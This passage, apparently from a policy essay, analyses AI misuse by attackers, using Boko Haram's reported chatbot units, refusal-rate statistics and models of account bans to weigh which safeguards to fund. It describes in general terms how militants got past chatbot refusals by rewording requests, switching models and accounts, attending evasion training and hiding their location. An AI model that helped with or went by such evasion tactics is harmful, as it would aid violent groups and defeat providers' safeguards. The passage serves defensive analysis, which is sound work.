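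An AI's silence can hurt a defender if the attacker takes it as a sign of weakness. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker can't tell which. The attacker makes a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. Now add a helpful AI that can prove the defender's strength. If the defender is strong, the AI proves it, which prevents the attack and raises the payoff to 3. But if the AI says nothing, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and makes a major attack, and the defender's payoff is −10. The average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, so the defender would be better off if the AI had credibly promised never to comment. This example works only if the game isn't zero-sum.

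### Checking the user as well as the question

The impossibility result does not apply if the AI can give the two sides different advice. Mattsson and colleagues suggest screening users in advance, which laboratories already do. According to Mosk, Anthropic and OpenAI restrict high-risk cyber work in the public versions of some models and offer less restricted versions of the same underlying models only to vetted security professionals.

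OpenAI and Anthropic have differed in how widely they give access to trusted users. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that checks identities and grew to include thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Anthropic began with a much smaller group for Mythos Preview. According to Mosk, it gave the model to twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, and said it would not make the model generally available. Eight weeks later, it extended access to about 150 more organisations.

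These policies are mostly about who gets a capability, while the laboratory in Landolt and colleagues' model chooses only when to release it. Their model has a single defender who gets everything at once, so it can't be used to compare giving access to thousands of users with giving it to a few dozen. A larger group reaches more defenders and protects more software, but it is harder to vet, and an attacker has a better chance of getting in by posing as a defender. Mattsson and colleagues point out that an attacker might behave well for a long time to obtain valuable advice later, so screening works only if the attacker would lose more by imitating a defender than it would gain from the advice.

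### What a decision-maker can use now

Some of the advice doesn't depend on exact numbers. A laboratory that gives defenders early access should check that those defenders have enough staff to test and ship patches. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the speed of writing and testing patches affected attacks more than any of the attacker's abilities did. An AI company should compare the price of finding faults with the price of repairing them before deciding to do more testing. A company that can't identify its users should decide openly how much help to attackers it will tolerate, rather than rely on careful wording to remove the problem.

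The models are much less useful for setting the length of a head start or the size of a budget. The table lists the inputs this would require.

| Missing input | Decision it affects | What the researchers used |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's chance of completing a step in a week | Length of a head start | Estimates by GPT-5.1 |
| Cost to the laboratory of a week's delay | Length of a head start | A range of possible values |
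| Time until attackers get an equivalent model | Whether a head start helps at all | An illustrative average of about a year |
| Attackers' rewards and search costs | Spending on finding and repair | Illustrative numbers |
| Harm done by a fault that auditors miss | Where to send auditors | Nothing yet |
| Attackers' chance of passing as defenders | Size of the trusted group | Nothing yet |

Defenders could measure some of this. Glasswing's participants know how long they took to find, patch and test each flaw, and those times could replace GPT-5.1's estimates for the defender. Many software makers can also see which version their customers are running, and so how quickly patches spread, for which Landolt and colleagues had to use an industry average of 63 days. The attackers' figures will be harder to get because attackers have good reason to hide them.

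## Whether people who seek dangerous AI capabilities fit the assumptions

The hijackers of the early 1970s had no AI to help them get past metal detectors, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how attackers treat safeguards on AI. Some of the most detailed recent evidence comes from a study of AI use by Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge University, published the study in July 2026. It covers the movement's two rival factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's network, and Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS).

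She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members named six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Both factions had set up special units to manage the accounts, question the chatbots and turn the answers into advice for commanders. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts each unit at five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass their questions up to a commander or the unit.

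Former members may exaggerate, or tell a researcher what they think she wants to hear. Because so few fighters had access to the chatbots, some of the 27 may also have been repeating what others told them. Only about ten spoke about using AI for explosives, according to N1's *Kako teroristi koriste umjetnu inteligenciju za izgradnju bombi*, a Croatian summary of Al Jazeera's reporting. But Juelich had studied the conflict for almost a decade, and members of two rival factions with different trainers described much the same practices. She did not measure how much AI improved the group's attacks, so her study is better evidence of what the group tried than of whether it worked.

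The evidence is also about older models. Press accounts differ on when the interviews took place, but the AI use they describe runs from 2023 to mid-2025, and most of it dates from 2024. AI companies say their safeguards have improved a lot since then.

### Noticing the defences

Nigerian troops dug trenches that stopped a motorcycle attack by ISWAP, and the group then asked a chatbot how to jump them, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Boko Haram now prompts AI?*. ISWAP apparently hadn't planned for the trenches, but it adapted after encountering them, as did the men who attacked Istanbul's airport in 2016.

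Boko Haram learned about AI safeguards partly in the same way, since any user can see when a chatbot refuses a request. Foreign jihadists, some of them linked to the Islamic State, also held training sessions between 2023 and 2025 that covered how to get around the chatbots' restrictions. Between 30 and 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the trainees used encrypted laptops and software that can hide a user's location. The group therefore seems to have expected to be monitored, even if it couldn't see how.

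The first assumption holds fairly well for Boko Haram, and training can spread what one group has discovered to others that have never encountered the safeguard. Providers therefore have a reason to consider refusals and monitoring separately. A refusal shows the user at once which request failed, so the user can change it and try again. If a provider also reviews all of an account's requests and closes the account some days later, the user learns much less about what led to the closure. The AI units handled questions from many fighters, so one account could contain a revealing mixture of questions about weapons, bombs and tactics. However, the units spread their questions over several platforms, and each provider saw only some of them.

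### What users do after a refusal or a ban

Juelich's interviewees described refusals as manageable. Trained users reworded the request or asked the foreign trainers for help, and they switched accounts if a provider blocked one or if using it became risky. ASIS International adds that when one model refused a question, they tried another model. Some safeguards may still have held, because ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as claiming that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards".

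Neither HSToday nor ASIS International mentions anybody who gave up. But the members of an AI unit had the job of getting answers, so they would be the least likely to stop after a refusal. Someone who asked once and lost interest would have had little to tell a researcher.

Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported counterterrorism organisation, tested how often more than two dozen leading models refused thousands of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. The models fully refused only 57% of the time, according to a New York Times article quoted on the link page skybrian. They refused about 80% of prompts about explosives, but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons.

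An attacker who can switch models needs only one to answer. If six models each independently refuse 57% of requests, the chance that all six refuse is 0.57⁶, or about 3%. The table gives the chance of getting past at least one of them. The first two rows use Tech Against Terrorism's average rates, which may not apply to Boko Haram's six chatbots. The last two rows use hypothetical improvements.

| Chance of a full refusal | Chance that at least one of six models does not fully refuse |
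|---|---|
| 57% at every model | 97% |
| 80% at every model | 74% |
| 80% at five models, 99% at one | 68% |
| 99% at every model | 6% |

Real models probably tend to refuse the same requests, which makes trying more of them less useful. If all six refused exactly the same requests, an attacker would do no better with six models than with one, and at a 57% refusal rate, 43% of requests would get through. An answer that isn't a full refusal may also be incomplete or wrong. Whether or not refusals are independent, making one provider nearly perfect achieves little if the other five stay as they are. Juelich made the same point, saying "We are only as strong as the weakest one" in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

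How much an account ban limits a user depends on how quickly the provider finds and closes accounts and how quickly the user replaces them. Suppose a provider takes ten days on average to find and close an account. A unit with spare accounts and foreign helpers might replace it in a day, and would then have access 10/11, or 91%, of the time. Someone acting alone who needed 30 days to set up a new account would have access only 25% of the time. OpenAI says that it can also block related accounts, which would slow replacement.

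The interviews are less informative about open-weight models. HSToday describes accounts and paid subscriptions, which suggests the group was moving between hosted models. As long as at least one of them answered its requests, the group had no reason to run a model itself. So we can't tell from its behaviour how many attackers would switch to an open-weight model if every hosted provider had strong safeguards. In the earlier three-route example, hosted safeguards were the better first purchase only if more than a fifth of attackers would not switch.

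There is some reason to think that a group like this would switch from a chatbot app to a model on its own computer. It already had dedicated laptops, trained staff and technical help from abroad, and the model would work offline and could not alert anyone. But running a capable model takes better hardware and more skill than using a chatbot app, which requires no expertise.

AI can also make it easier to switch methods. The group could ask a chatbot instead of finding someone with experience of crossing trenches. If AI often shortens the time it takes to learn a new method, defenders should become more cautious about safeguards that are worth buying only if the attacker can't easily switch, including physical safeguards that have nothing to do with AI.

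### Whether the group chose well

The AI units seem to have tried to choose well. They compared the chatbots' answers to find the most useful ones. After a failed operation, they told the chatbots what had happened and asked what to change. One former fighter said the group had once lost 60 of the 200 men it sent on an attack, and had then learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

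The motorcycle jumps are harder to judge. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died practising and eight made the jump. The plan may have been a terrible mistake, or ISWAP's commanders may have valued their fighters so little that they considered the deaths acceptable for getting into a fortified base. We can't tell which from the number of deaths alone.

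They may also have trusted the chatbot too much. "We believe it knows everything," one former member said, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. An attacker who believes this will sometimes follow bad advice, and those mistakes should become rarer as models improve. This would raise the reliability λ in the quantal response formula. In the earlier example with two targets, doubling λ from 0.55 to 1.1 would raise the chance that the attacker picks the better one from 75% to 90%. A patrol schedule designed around the mistakes attackers made in 2024 could therefore be less effective a few years later.

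The third assumption seems roughly right for Boko Haram, in that the group looked for better options and learned from failures. But the evidence does not support treating the group as an attacker that never errs.

### Whether it wanted the most damage

The fourth assumption fits less well. The former members talked about improving bombs and identifying captured weapons, but also about losing fewer of their own men. Suppose an attack by 200 fighters would do 100 units of damage and the group would lose 60 men, while an attack by 20 fighters would do 60 units of damage and the group would lose five. If the group gives each of its own deaths the same weight as a unit of damage, the large attack is worth 40 to it and the small one 55. A model in which the attacker counts only damage would wrongly predict the large attack. The 100 would still be a correct upper limit on the harm, as usual with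 minimax, but the defender might prepare for a mass assault and be less ready for a small unit.

Boko Haram's use of AI also remained conventional, meaning that it did not involve chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but some interviewees expressed openness to mass-casualty weapons. In the passage The Decoder quotes, Juelich reports "strong enthusiasm for AI" and, separately, that some members said the group had previously considered such weapons. Chow makes the stronger claim that terrorists are enthusiastic about using AI to help develop mass-casualty weapons, which seems to combine Juelich's two points.

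Neither HSToday nor The Decoder reports why the group kept to conventional weapons. It is unlikely that every member objected to the alternatives, given what some members said. Chatbot refusals may have contributed, but the group got past at least some refusals about explosives, and Tech Against Terrorism found that models refused questions about improvised chemical weapons less often than questions about explosives. Those tests used more recent models, so they are only weak evidence of how chatbots would have responded to the group in 2024.

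The two remaining explanations seem more plausible. The group may have lacked the skills, materials and laboratory to make anything worse than bombs. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) argues that mass-casualty attacks have generally been limited more by capability than by motivation. Or the group may have had little use for worse weapons, because its immediate problems were trenches, broken guns and losses in battle. More capable models could remove the first obstacle but not the second. The interviews don't distinguish between these explanations, so an analyst should be careful about treating conventional use as proof that the group would never want anything else.

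If the obstacle was a lack of skill, it is unclear how far current models remove it. Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models about weapons of mass destruction and judged that a third gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack. But the laboratory trial with novices showed that getting useful text is different from producing a working weapon.

Juelich and others think attention to the worst weapons has distracted people from more ordinary misuse. She wants governments and companies to concentrate on what she calls the "operational middle ground". Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) argues that US laboratories have focused on keeping AI from helping with weapons of mass destruction while simpler attacks are more likely. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, expects AI to be mostly a "force multiplier" that improves what groups can already do.

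They are probably right about which misuse is more common. Which one does more harm also depends on how often each attack happens and how bad it is. If AI added one death to each of 200 bombings a year, it would cause 200 more deaths a year. If it also raised the yearly chance of an epidemic that killed 100,000 people by 0.1 percentage points, it would add 100 expected deaths a year. An increase of 0.3 points would add 300, making the epidemic the larger problem. These figures are invented, and the interviews can't be used to estimate the real ones.

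A three-stage model with only one attack would miss the bombings' combined harm. An analyst can avoid this by measuring damage per year instead of per attack, and by letting the attacker choose between many small attacks and a rare attempt at a large one.

### Whether its aims will last

Interviews covering two or three years can't establish whether a group's aims are stable. Boko Haram had reportedly considered mass-casualty weapons before, which suggests that its interest in them has varied, or that it lost interest when it found no practical way to get them. The two factions are also rivals and may develop in different directions, so it would be unwise to model them as a single attacker with fixed aims.

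The group's methods changed faster than most governments buy safeguards. It began using AI in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and had specialised units and trained commanders by mid-2025. A provider can revise its monitoring in weeks when users change their methods, but a government can't change a stockpile or a network of detectors that quickly.

### States, criminals and lone attackers

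Boko Haram's AI units had money, staff and foreign trainers. A state has far more of all three and a lone attacker may have none, so either may behave differently from the units. An analyst would need to check the records for the kind of attacker in question. AI companies publish reports about misuse they have detected, including an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and courts and police hold evidence about individuals. The guesses in the last three columns of the table are only a starting point, since they are based on what each kind of attacker usually wants and has the resources to do.

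| Assumption | Boko Haram, from the interviews | State spies (guess) | Criminal groups (guess) | Lone attackers (guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices defences | Supported, though sometimes only after meeting them | Probably, often in advance | Probably, since they can trade advice | Often only after meeting them |
| Can switch | Supported between hosted models, untested for open-weight ones | Probably, perhaps to a model of their own | Probably, to another victim or method | Doubtful without help |
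| Chooses well | Partly supported | Probably | Probably, since money gives quick feedback | Varies a great deal |
| Seeks the most damage | Mostly contradicted for its use of AI | Unlikely, since they want secrets | Unlikely, since they want payment | Depends on the person |
| Has stable aims | Untested | Probably, for years | Probably, while it pays | Doubtful |

Spies usually want to stay inside a computer system unnoticed. Causing an obvious disaster would draw attention to them, so a model that assumes they seek the most damage would lead the defender to protect the wrong systems. A better measure would be the value of the information they could take and how long they could keep taking it. However, some states may want to cause damage in a war, and they could use the same access to do so. This would be a reason to solve the model separately for espionage and sabotage.

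Criminals who lock a hospital's computers for ransom also do damage as a means to something else, in this case money. They may attack a small company that will pay quickly instead of a power station whose failure would bring the police and the army after them. Their outside option is other crime, so a safeguard that makes AI-assisted extortion less profitable could reduce extortion and still leave them free to commit fraud.

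Lone attackers differ too much for any one set of aims to fit them all. In 2021 British police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow, after he discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. He wanted to kill one particular person, so a model that ranked targets by the likely number of deaths would not have predicted his choice. The chatbot's role was not to give technical advice, so a filter for questions about weapons might not have flagged the conversations.

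*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI will reinforce an existing trend towards violence by lone actors. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) describes a study by Broekaert and Webber, which found that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly in 2025. But if the number of people using chatbots doubles, the number of plotters using them should roughly double too, even if the chatbots make none of them more dangerous. Comparing the rise in these plots with the growth of ordinary use would show whether wider adoption accounts for it.

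People who don't belong to an organisation may still be able to draw on the skills of one. Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works on online threats, saw extremists on the messaging app Telegram share prompts, discuss how to get the answers they wanted and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. N1 reports that Islamic State supporters use an online forum to discuss ways around AI safeguards. A person who follows these discussions might act more like a member of a trained unit than like a novice, so the useful distinction may be whether someone has help.

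### The cases nobody sees

Most known cases involve people who were caught, left their group or used a service that somebody was monitoring. This especially skews estimates of how many attackers would stay with hosted models. Suppose 60 of 100 attackers use hosted models and 40 use open-weight ones, and providers catch half of the attackers on their services. The providers then know of 30 cases, all on hosted models, and an analyst who treated these as a fair sample would conclude that nobody uses open-weight models.

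Bans are just as hard to interpret. A provider can't distinguish a banned user who gives up from one who moves to a competitor, since both stop using its service. The provider's count of closed accounts therefore shows that its monitoring catches people, but not whether the bans prevent harm.

Companies also choose what to publish about themselves, and they have more reason to report misuse they stopped than misuse they missed. However, a company that wants strict rules for the whole industry might gain from publishing alarming cases. Former militants have different motives, so agreement between their accounts and the companies' records about the same period would be reassuring. Comparing the two would be more useful than gathering another set of reports from either side alone.

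Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where officials and AI companies could combine this information while protecting secrets. The centre could also try to track people after a ban. If companies compared details of closed accounts and found that 30 of 100 banned users had reappeared on another service within a month, they would know that at least 30% had switched. Some of the other 70 might have given up, but others might have found an open-weight model or hidden their identity better, so the true figure could be much higher. Even the minimum would show that at least some of a ban's apparent benefit was lost when users moved to another provider, and roughly how much.

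### What to buy against different attackers

For organised groups, the evidence favours safeguards that cover all providers of hosted models over an expensive improvement at one of them. It also favours monitoring that recognises related accounts, because a group can quickly replace a single account. Neither measure would stop a group that runs its own model, and nobody knows how many groups would do that if they had to.

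Safeguards outside AI also have to match the attack. Screening DNA orders would have done nothing about the bombs, guns and raids that Boko Haram asked about. Every route to those attacks involves getting weapons and explosives and reaching the target, although the trenches show that an attacker may look for a way around defences at those steps too.

Refusals and bans at hosted providers may be worth more against lone attackers, since somebody with no trainers or spare accounts has fewer ways to continue. But counting the attackers of each kind isn't enough, because some may be able to do more damage than others. Suppose 90 of 100 people seeking help with a biological attack are acting alone and would stay with a hosted model, while the other ten belong to organised groups that would switch to an open-weight one. If all of them could do equal damage, 90% of the danger would come from people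 who stay. That is far above the one-fifth threshold, so hosted safeguards would be the better first purchase.

If each of the ten members of organised groups could do 50 times as much damage as each of the 90 lone attackers, people who stay would account for only 90/(90 + 500), or 15%, of the danger. The government should then buy screening first. Screening becomes the better first purchase once a group member is 36 times as dangerous as a lone attacker, or only nine times if open-weight models are as useful to attackers as hosted ones.
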